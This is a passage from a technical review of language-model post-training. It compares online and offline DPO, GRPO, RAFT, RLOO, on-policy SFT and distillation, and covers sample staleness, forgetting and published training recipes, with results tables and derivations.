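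where $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. A random correct–incorrect pair gives the same direction on average, so the two methods differ mainly in noise and in how much each prompt counts. With eight responses, GRPO gives a prompt with four correct answers a weight of 2 and a prompt with one correct answer a weight of 0.875, while DPO weights them equally. GRPO also had a very small KL penalty.

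This probably also explains why the results did not change substantially when Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair or added the GRPO loss to it. The equivalence disappears when the reference stays fixed or the reward is a graded score, as in the chat runs. In those runs, online DPO beat GRPO by 5 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to it by 4 points on ArenaHard with the GPT-4o judge.

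The losses therefore differ most when the samples are old or the reference model is far behind the current one. In a strictly online run on right-or-wrong tasks, most of the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning disappears.

### How old the samples can be

In the mathematics runs, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing every time. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a formula for the age of such samples, measured in updates. If the generator copies the latest weights every $m$ batches, with a fixed delay of $n$ updates, then batch number $l$, counting from zero, has age $(l \bmod m)+n$. Refreshing every 100 updates with no delay therefore gives samples that are 0 to 99 updates old, or about 50 on average.

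DPO should tolerate response pairs sampled from an older policy because its update never divides by the probability that policy gave a response, and it has no baseline term that grows as the old and current policies drift apart. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, using old pairs also leaves DPO's ideal policy unchanged, though the model may learn less from them.

GRPO needs more care with old samples. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates with samples up to 127 updates old. GRPO averaged 39.0% accuracy over five benchmarks, and per-token importance weights raised that only to 40.7%. The paper's own loss, which doesn't use such weights, reached 46.4% and stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% for refresh intervals from 8 to 128 updates. In the Humanline experiments, Liu and colleagues' modified GRPO could sample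 up to 64 times less often on mathematics without losing accuracy.

Reusing samples does harm training once they are old enough. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) fills gaps in each GRPO-style batch with saved groups of responses. Drawing these groups at random from a buffer the size of one batch gave slightly worse results than selecting them carefully. With a buffer ten times as large, training collapsed. Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay of online IPO is a more extreme case, because a pair could come from a policy thousands of updates away from the one being trained.

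Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs suggest that the number of updates alone isn't a good measure of how old samples are. In those runs, $s=100$ was too unstable to use, and even $s=32$ would have meant a full pass over the 1,000 prompts between refreshes. The runs used the same learning rate as the mathematics runs but a much weaker KL penalty, smaller batches and different optimiser settings. How far the policy moves between refreshes probably matters more than the number of updates. Developers can measure this directly with the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the samples.

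## Supervised methods trained on the model's own samples

Online DPO and GRPO make nearly the same update on right-or-wrong tasks, and both lower the probability of the model's own bad answers. A supervised loss only raises the likelihood of the responses in the training data. Training with this loss on samples from the current policy therefore shows how much a model can improve from fresh samples when the loss doesn't explicitly lower the probability of bad ones.

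### Sampling, scoring and keeping the best

RAFT and ReST, the best-known methods of this kind, follow the same loop:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. A filter discards the weaker ones. RAFT keeps the best response to each prompt, while ReST keeps every response above a reward threshold.
4. The policy trains on the remaining responses with the ordinary SFT loss.
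5. The updated policy writes the next set.

With two responses per prompt, RAFT is the same as online Bo2. Its advantage over plain SFT should come mostly from repeated rounds of sampling and training, as in the three-response example. The RAFT run that did worse than DPO in the 2023 grid of losses and pair sources had only one round.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, ran the full loop against reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, open models from 2023, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. The method they favour, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), comes from 2019 work by Kool and colleagues. It draws $k$ responses per prompt like RAFT but uses all of them. The weight on each response is its reward minus the average reward of the others. With two responses scored $R_1$ and $R_2$, the updates are

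$$\text{RLOO: }\tfrac12(R_1-R_2)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\qquad\text{RAFT: }\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

Both methods sample from the current policy and use the same reward model, so the loss is the main difference between them. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO without the clipping or the bias in its reward estimates.

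| Method | Responses per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Fixed human pairs | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

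RAFT does well for such a simple loss. With four responses per prompt, its win rate averages 59.5% over the three columns, compared with 61.9% for RLOO, 55.8% for DPO, 54.6% for REINFORCE and 42.9% for PPO. A win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so four-response RAFT and RLOO are too close to distinguish on dialogue. RAFT's lead over REINFORCE may come from the extra samples, since REINFORCE used only one response per prompt.

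PPO's results here are weak evidence of how well it works in general. On Llama dialogue its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO and RAFT with four responses, so the run appears to have failed. Among the online methods in that column, those with longer answers nearly always had higher win rates, and AI judges tend to favour length.

### What RAFT loses by ignoring the size of a reward gap

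In theory, explicitly lowering the probability of fresh low-reward samples only makes each training step less noisy. Comparing RLOO with RAFT isn't a clean test of this, because RLOO also uses how much the rewards differ, while RAFT uses only how they rank. That difference probably mattered in two experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues.

In the first experiment, adding random noise to the rewards lowered the reward that both RAFT and RLOO achieved, but RAFT's fell much more when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or 5. Suppose one of two responses is truly better by 1 point. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 3, the better response scores higher only about 59% of the time, so RAFT trains on the worse one about 41% of the time. RLOO's average update stays the same because the noise averages out, although each step is noisier.

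They then raised the KL penalty, which both methods can include in the reward by using $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the score. With $\beta$ at 0.25 or more, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference policy. This may be because of how the two methods behave at the optimum $\pi^*$, where every response has the same penalised reward, $\beta\log Z$. RLOO's update there is zero, while RAFT still picks a winner, in effect at random, and trains on it at full weight. RAFT's updates average out to zero, but each one still moves the policy.

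### From GRPO to supervised fine-tuning

A more recent experiment starts from reinforcement learning and removes parts until only a supervised loss remains. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, wanted to shorten the reasoning that models write before an answer. GRPO's weight on a response is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, plus a term from the KL penalty. They made four changes:

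1. They removed the KL penalty. It keeps a policy in the region where a learned reward model is reliable, but a program can check both correctness and length.
2. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation. When all the responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the division magnifies tiny differences. It also hides the size of the gap, since two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 get the same weights as two with rewards of 2 and 0.
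3. They stopped subtracting the group average. They argue that the average helps a weak model explore, whereas these models already reason well and only need to favour their shorter solutions.
4. They set the reward to 1 for a correct answer of at most 3,500 tokens and to 0 for anything else.

The weight is now 1 or 0, and the update for a group of $G$ responses becomes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

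where $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens. This is the SFT update, applied to the model's own filtered samples. It is also REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and no baseline, so for fresh samples the line between supervised and reinforcement learning disappears.

A general identity makes clear what such an update optimises. If $f(y)$ is any fixed score, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big]$$

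Training on fresh samples with weight $f$ therefore raises the average of $f$. If $f$ is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, that average is the pass rate, so training makes failures less common even though no response has a negative weight.

The identity also explains a collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw in training. Dividing each response by its own length makes $f$ equal to the reward divided by the length. A policy that always answers correctly in 1,000 tokens then averages 0.001, less than the 0.002 averaged by one that answers correctly in 100 tokens only 20% of the time. In their runs with this division, both length and accuracy fell to near zero after about 250 steps. Training was stable when they instead divided by the length of the longest response in the batch, which weights every token equally.

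The experiments used two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on text from R1. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and average response length, and includes three of the ten baselines.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| SFT on its own concise answers, fixed set (CRST) | 55.6 | 7,892 | 71.6 | 8,089 |
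| Reinforcement learning with a similar length cut-off (ThinkPrune) | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| Reinforcement learning toward a length target (LASER) | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT shortened the smaller model's responses by almost 80%. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9, but the gain comes mainly from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it's safest to say that accuracy stayed the same. ThinkPrune is the closest comparison for the loss, because it also gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a length limit. It was less accurate and produced longer responses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that subtracting a group average penalizes correct answers that run slightly over the limit. On-policy SFT also needed about half the memory and half the time per step, and response length settled after about 300 steps instead of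 500.

This is only indirect evidence about preference tuning, because the models could already write short correct answers and a program judged them without error. With a learned reward model, the first of the four changes would be risky, since Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimising a reward model without a KL penalty makes the text less coherent. The result does show that a purely supervised loss can match or beat reinforcement learning when the reward is reliable and the model already succeeds often.

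### How fresh the samples must be for a supervised loss

Zhao and colleagues credit the success to on-policy data. They tested this with an "off-policy variant" of the 7B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In each of seven iterations, they generated a data set with the same sampling and filter, then trained on it for one pass. Each set covered as many questions as 50 steps of the on-policy run, so the seven sets together matched 350 steps. The variant shortened responses only modestly and lost substantial accuracy, while on-policy SFT shortened them quickly and kept its accuracy. The paper shows these results only as curves.

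The data are described as fixed, but they were fixed only within an iteration, since each iteration used a new set. The description doesn't identify the checkpoint that generated each set. If it was the latest one, the variant is a semi-online run that refreshes its samples every 50 steps, and its failure would mean that a supervised loss works only with very recent samples. That would be surprising, because semi-online DPO on mathematics did as well when its samples were refreshed every 100 updates as when they were refreshed at every update. If the starting model generated all seven sets, the variant is close to offline training and its failure is much less surprising.

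Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, gives stronger evidence of sensitivity. At 1.0, the samples follow the policy's own probabilities. At 0.3 and 0.6, responses became far too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising and training never converged.

Supervised training on samples drawn at a temperature other than 1 is off-policy, even if the policy has just generated them. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each round it samples at a temperature of 0.6 and fits those samples exactly. With no reward at all, the first token's probability rises to 0.66 after one round, 0.76 after two and 0.99 after five, because each round trains the model on a sharper version of its own distribution. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution in the same way.

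### Turning supervised answers into a reward

RAFT and on-policy SFT need a reward model or an answer checker. Other methods use the answers in an ordinary SFT dataset to score the model's own samples.

In *One-Token Rollout* (OTR; Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model samples only the next token at each position of a dataset response, given the preceding text from the dataset. It draws 256 candidates at a temperature of 1.3. The reward is 1 for a candidate that matches the dataset's token and $-0.1$ for one that doesn't. The method then applies a policy-gradient update on these candidates. This takes about as long as SFT because the model never writes a full response.

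Ming and colleagues trained five open models on 5,000 mathematics problems with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. OTR beat SFT on the average of seven mathematics benchmarks for every model. The gains ranged from 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B (34.5 with SFT, 35.8 with OTR) to 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B (37.0 with SFT, 45.6 with OTR). OTR also beat SFT on average in code and general reasoning. Ming and colleagues take these results as strong evidence for the value of on-policy data.

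The identity above suggests another reading. Let $p$ be the model's probability for the dataset token and $\beta$ the reward for a mismatch. At a sampling temperature of 1, the average reward is $p+\beta(1-p)$, so the average update is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[p+\beta(1-p)\big]=(1-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\, p=(1-\beta)\,p\,\nabla_\theta\log p$$

SFT's update for the same token is $\nabla_\theta\log p$. Apart from a constant, OTR multiplies this update by $p$, which gives very little weight to tokens the model assigns low probability. Computing this weight requires no sampling. Ming and colleagues note that OTR with $\beta=0$ approximates dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which applies the same weight to a fixed dataset. The gain over SFT could therefore come mostly from applying a different loss to the original text.

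The formula also predicts that the penalty for wrong tokens will matter little, because it changes only the size of the update. This is only roughly true at the temperature of 1.3 that Ming and colleagues used. Qwen3-4B averaged 45.61 on mathematics with the penalty of $-0.1$ and 45.58 without it, and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 35.76 and 35.31. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B keeps nearly all of its mathematics gain over SFT, and Qwen2.5-3B keeps about two thirds. Ming and colleagues call the penalty crucial, and the general reasoning tests partly support this. On those tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 30.41 after SFT, 30.57 after OTR without the penalty and 31.57 after OTR with it, but Qwen2.5-3B did slightly better without it.

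RL with supervised reward (RLSR) samples whole responses. In Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares each with the dataset's answer. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

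Here $E$ is the embedding and $y^*$ is the dataset's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on one set of 100,000 examples, the AlpacaEval win rate was 21.01% after SFT, 26.34% after RLSR and 30.73% after SFT followed by RLSR. Using the dataset's answers to judge the model's own text worked better than training the model to copy them, and doing both worked best.

But RLSR changes both the source of the text and the loss, and a response can earn a high reward without matching the dataset's wording. None of the three runs uses a plain SFT loss on the highest-scoring samples, so they don't show which change matters. SFT was also better at some skills. On HumanEval, a coding test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.71% before any of this training, 65.24% after SFT on a different dataset, and 56.71% or 62.80% after RLSR, depending on the embedding model.

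### A teacher that grades the student's own tokens

Because OTR always gives the model the dataset's preceding text, the model never practises continuing from its own mistakes. *On-policy distillation* removes that limit. A smaller student model writes the response, and a stronger teacher model gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student chose. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from an AI company, uses a reward for each token of

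$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text the student has written so far. Averaged over the student's samples, this is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, which is predictable from everything before it.

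Comparing three methods can separate the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of a dense signal, meaning feedback on every token. SFT on a teacher's text provides a dense signal but uses the teacher's samples. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards uses the model's own samples but provides only one number per response. On-policy distillation uses the model's own samples and provides feedback on every token.

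In the Qwen3 Technical Report, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after off-policy distillation. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while adding on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. Both second stages train on the student's own samples, so the extra 6.8 points and the tenfold reduction in GPU hours must come from the feedback. The teacher's feedback helps more partly because it is denser and partly because it supplies knowledge that a right-or-wrong check doesn't contain.

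Thinking Machines then held the dense signal roughly constant and changed the samples. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on a larger reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation from that checkpoint reached 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four samples each. They estimate that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%. That estimate extrapolates a trend, and the two methods also use different teachers and directions of the KL divergence, so this is not a clean ablation either. The comparison still suggests that dense feedback helps much more on text the student would write itself.

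A model with no knowledge of a subject almost never writes the relevant tokens, so training only on its own samples gives a teacher little relevant text to grade. For this reason, Thinking Machines first ran SFT on a teacher's text.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task often damages its other abilities, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. As with preference-tuning gains, this damage could come from the supervised loss or from the supervised data. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) varied the two separately.

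Each run trained a Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5 model of up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The SFT runs used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. In the table, the *gain* is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the *drop* is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points, and a negative drop is a small improvement.

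| Model and task | Gain, SFT | Gain, REINFORCE | Gain, GRPO | Drop, SFT | Drop, REINFORCE | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 7.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
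| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

SFT learned the instruction task best and forgot the most on every task. REINFORCE here uses a 0/1 reward without a baseline, so apart from any KL penalty its update is the same as on-policy SFT. It forgot about as little as GRPO but usually learned less, by 53 points for Llama on the puzzles. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may explain part of its lead, because it gives more weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. Llama gained 60 points on the puzzles, so it must have started below 40%. Zhao and colleagues dropped this division without harm, but their models already solved most problems.

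Chen and colleagues varied the loss further by running GRPO with and without its KL penalty, always on fresh samples. The balance of gain and drop was similar, except for Llama on the instruction task. This counts against two other explanations for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. One is that the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The other, proposed in a concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues, is that GRPO's way of computing advantages protects the policy.

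They then kept the SFT loss and changed who wrote the text, using Qwen models on the instruction and knowledge tasks:

- **Expert text**, from Llama-3.3-70B, caused severe forgetting.
- **Text from the starting model**, filtered for correct answers and used for two passes, also caused severe forgetting.
- **Text from the current model**, filtered and redrawn at the start of each pass, reached about the same or higher accuracy on the target task than expert text did, with mild or no forgetting.

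Models trained with SFT on text saved from a reinforcement learning run also forgot less, similar to the earlier finding that replayed samples work about as well as fresh ones for Bo2. A supervised loss can thus preserve old abilities nearly as well as reinforcement learning if the training text stays close to what the current policy generates, and refreshing that text once per pass was enough.

Freshness alone doesn't easily explain the difference in forgetting. The first pass over the starting model's text should be the same as the first round of the redrawn version, so the two runs should have forgotten equally by then. Either most of the forgetting comes from the second pass over the same text, later rounds of the redrawn version undo some of it, or the runs used different settings. Settings matter a great deal. With text from the starting model, a learning rate ten times smaller reduced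 forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes.

A difference in learning rate also complicates the evidence from RLSR. On MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 32.95% to 23.11% after SFT on one dataset, but stayed at 32.72% with one RLSR reward and rose to 34.15% with the other. The SFT runs used a learning rate 30 times higher than RLSR's for this model, so larger steps may have caused some of the forgetting. However, RLSR's small steps may have been possible only because it trained on text the model had already written.

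It is less settled why on-policy text should protect old abilities. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows Chen and colleagues in attributing this to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT draws its samples from the target, which corresponds to the forward KL, while reinforcement learning draws them from the policy, which corresponds to the reverse KL. But the reverse KL is mode-seeking, so it should abandon old modes quickly, and it did in their simplest simulation, which represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. When the policy was a single bell curve, the forward KL lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and the reverse KL lost 0.70 for the same gain. When the policy had two curves, the forward KL still lost 0.12 of the overlap, while the reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the old one almost intact. Chen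 and colleagues think real models resemble the second case, but a one-dimensional simulation can't establish that.

Thinking Machines found a similar effect of the data source when they trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. This damaged its skills as an assistant, so they mixed in answers to general chat prompts to help it retain its earlier behaviour. Under the same supervised loss, Qwen3-8B's own answers preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. A stronger model's text can still work better for teaching a new task.

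## Comparisons of whole training pipelines

A developer chooses a whole training recipe, including a dataset, a judge, a loss, a compute budget and an order of stages. Most published claims that one method beats another are based on comparisons of whole recipes. These comparisons show how much fresh samples and the loss matter relative to the developer's other choices. One comparison also revealed an explanation for preference-tuning gains that involves neither fresh samples nor the loss.

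### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started every run from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2 from 2023. They split preference tuning into four parts and varied one at a time:

1. **Preference data.** They ran DPO on 14 public datasets.
2. **Algorithm.** They ran DPO and PPO on five of these datasets. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO trained on, and the policy answered the same prompts, so both methods used the same labels.
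3. **Reward model.** They kept PPO and its prompts fixed and changed the reward model's size and training data.
4. **Prompts.** They changed which unlabelled prompts the policy answered during PPO.

The choice of dataset mattered most. Across the 14 datasets, the DPO models' average scores over six benchmark categories ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback that averages separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. It raised instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8 and truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3. The abstract gives the gain from better data as up to 8% in these two categories, which understates the 12.7-point gain in truthfulness. No dataset changed factual knowledge scores by more than about a point.

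| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The study's better-known figures, 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, are the largest gaps in those areas. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems far more often, which may explain the gains there.

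On UltraFeedback, DPO added 4.2 points to the SFT model's score and PPO added another 1.2. DPO therefore achieved more than three quarters of PPO's gain over SFT without any fresh samples. Its share was smaller when averaged over the five datasets, where DPO added 0.9 points and PPO another 0.7, mostly because DPO on Chatbot Arena votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3.

The gap between DPO and PPO also includes the effect of PPO's separate reward model. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53.0% to 58.0%. The policy, loss and sampling method stayed the same. This gain in mathematics was twice the largest gap between PPO and DPO, but the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. Using prompts closer to the test tasks also improved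 mathematics but barely changed the average.

### Well-tuned and badly tuned PPO

Poorly chosen PPO settings can hide whatever its fresh samples contribute. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks when the most successful commercial chatbots used PPO. They started with a plain version of PPO and added three improvements in turn. The table gives a reward score for dialogue with Llama 2 7B and the percentage of programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved. The model had 5 attempts per problem on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests.

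| Training | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + slowly moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

Normalising advantages rescales PPO's credit for each token in the same way that REINFORCE rescales its rewards. Every PPO row uses fresh samples, yet the plain version halves a coding model's score on APPS and the version in the last row raises it. The last improvement moves the reference policy towards the trained one, so part of its gain may come from a weaker constraint. Tuning made little difference on dialogue.

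Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can ideally reach from a set of pairs minimises the DPO loss on those pairs. They show that other policies minimise it too, and that these can favour responses outside the data. In their simulation with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept it low.

Their dialogue comparison suggests that fresh samples close much of the gap between DPO and PPO. DPO trained on the fixed human pairs scored 0.611, and PPO scored 0.718. Iterative DPO, with labels from a reward model, scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap. But iterative DPO changed the labeller as well as the samples, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the samples.

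Better fixed data also helped a lot. On a safety dataset, DPO from a general SFT model produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Running SFT on the dataset's safe responses first raised that to 71.8%, and then removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it further to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, and PPO reached 99.5%. PPO's answers were also much more helpful than those of either DPO model.

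The coding results favour PPO most strongly. On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO scored 34.2% with the 34B model, below both SFT and PPO. On CodeContests, ordinary DPO learned to write meaningless code and solved no problems. Yet Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO and GRPO tie on mathematics. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues used solutions from the dataset as the chosen responses whenever all five of the model's attempts at a problem failed, so much of the text wasn't the model's own. They also tuned PPO carefully, but their main text describes no similar search for DPO. With the 7B model, however, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% SFT solved.

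### A judge stronger than the teacher

In 2023, developers of many open models ran SFT on answers written by GPT-3.5, then preference tuning on labels from GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, which developers credited to preference tuning. But the SFT model had learned only from GPT-3.5, while the final model had also learned from GPT-4's judgments. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested whether this mismatch explains the gain. It calls the model that writes the SFT answers the *teacher* and the model that labels the pairs the *critic*.

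The experiments used base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and a fixed set of user prompts. The reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) recipe ran SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had barely helped Llama 7B in a test. It then ran DPO on the other 90%, pairing an answer from the teacher with one from the SFT model, which worked better than pairing two samples from the SFT model. The competing recipe ran SFT on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. The critic that supplied the preferences for DPO also judged the final evaluation, AlpacaEval, which should favour the model trained on those preferences.

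With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 or Claude as the critic, RLAIF clearly beat SFT, by more than 10 points in some cases. The exception was Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels, which gained much less. Sharma and colleagues then dropped the preference stage and ran SFT on answers written by the critic. SFT on the critic's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When the critic was also the teacher in the full RLAIF pipeline, the preference stage added little or nothing to SFT alone.

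Gains can also come from a third source, a stronger model that supplies the training data. SFT on GPT-4's answers does better than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers because a stronger model wrote the text, even though both use the same loss and neither trains on the model's own samples. RLAIF can pass on the same advantage through GPT-4's labels, so comparing it with SFT on weaker text will make an improvement that came from GPT-4 look like an effect of the loss or the samples.

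The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from the loss or the samples. All the preference tuning was offline DPO, so the experiment didn't test the effect of refreshing samples. The way Sharma and colleagues built their pairs also probably explains why SFT and DPO tied with a GPT-4 teacher. GPT-4 would usually rate its own answer above the SFT model's, making its answer the chosen response and the SFT model's the rejected one. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses when the current policy generates the rejected ones. The two recipes would therefore make nearly the same updates, at least early in training.

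Sharma and colleagues also swapped the preference data between two models, which tests the value of a model's own samples more directly. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Model trained | Pairs sampled from Llama 7B | Pairs sampled from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Mistral did slightly better on its own samples and Llama did slightly worse, but both differences are within the noise. The choice of base model changed the result by more than 20 points. However, both models had been through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, so their samples may have been quite similar.

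In a simulated bandit with 100 actions, Sharma and colleagues showed how imitation can beat preference tuning. The teacher's actions centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. SFT on 500,000 of the teacher's actions earned a higher average reward than preference tuning on 500,000 pairs from the student, even though the preference labels came from the true reward. The student's samples contained almost no actions as good as the teacher's, so preference tuning had few good actions to reinforce. The result could reverse if the student sometimes produced actions above the 80th percentile.

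The same mismatch may exist when people supply all the data. Contractors who write thousands of answers may not write detailed ones, but they often prefer detailed answers when they compare two. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as a reason why tuning on human preferences beats SFT on human demonstrations. AI models don't have the contractors' limitation, and having a model label a pair can cost more than having it write an answer, because it has to read both responses.

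### Recipes that developers have published

By 2025, open developers ran SFT on text from much stronger models, so a weak teacher could explain less of the gain from the next stage. The Allen Institute for AI, which did much of the work on Ivison and colleagues' study, established its approach in *Tulu 3* (2024) and described later recipes in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). *OffSeeker* (2026), which covers training agents for long research tasks, and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describe two alternatives.

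| Model | Preference tuning on fixed pairs | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO on 271,409 pairs, 19,444 of them built around the SFT model's own responses | PPO where a program can check the answer |
| OLMo 2 | DPO, following Tülu 3 | Reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer |
| Olmo 3 7B | DPO on about 260,000 pairs, most of them from other open models | Reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer |
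| OffSeeker | DPO on the SFT model's best and worst attempts | None |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | – | Online DPO with a learned judge |

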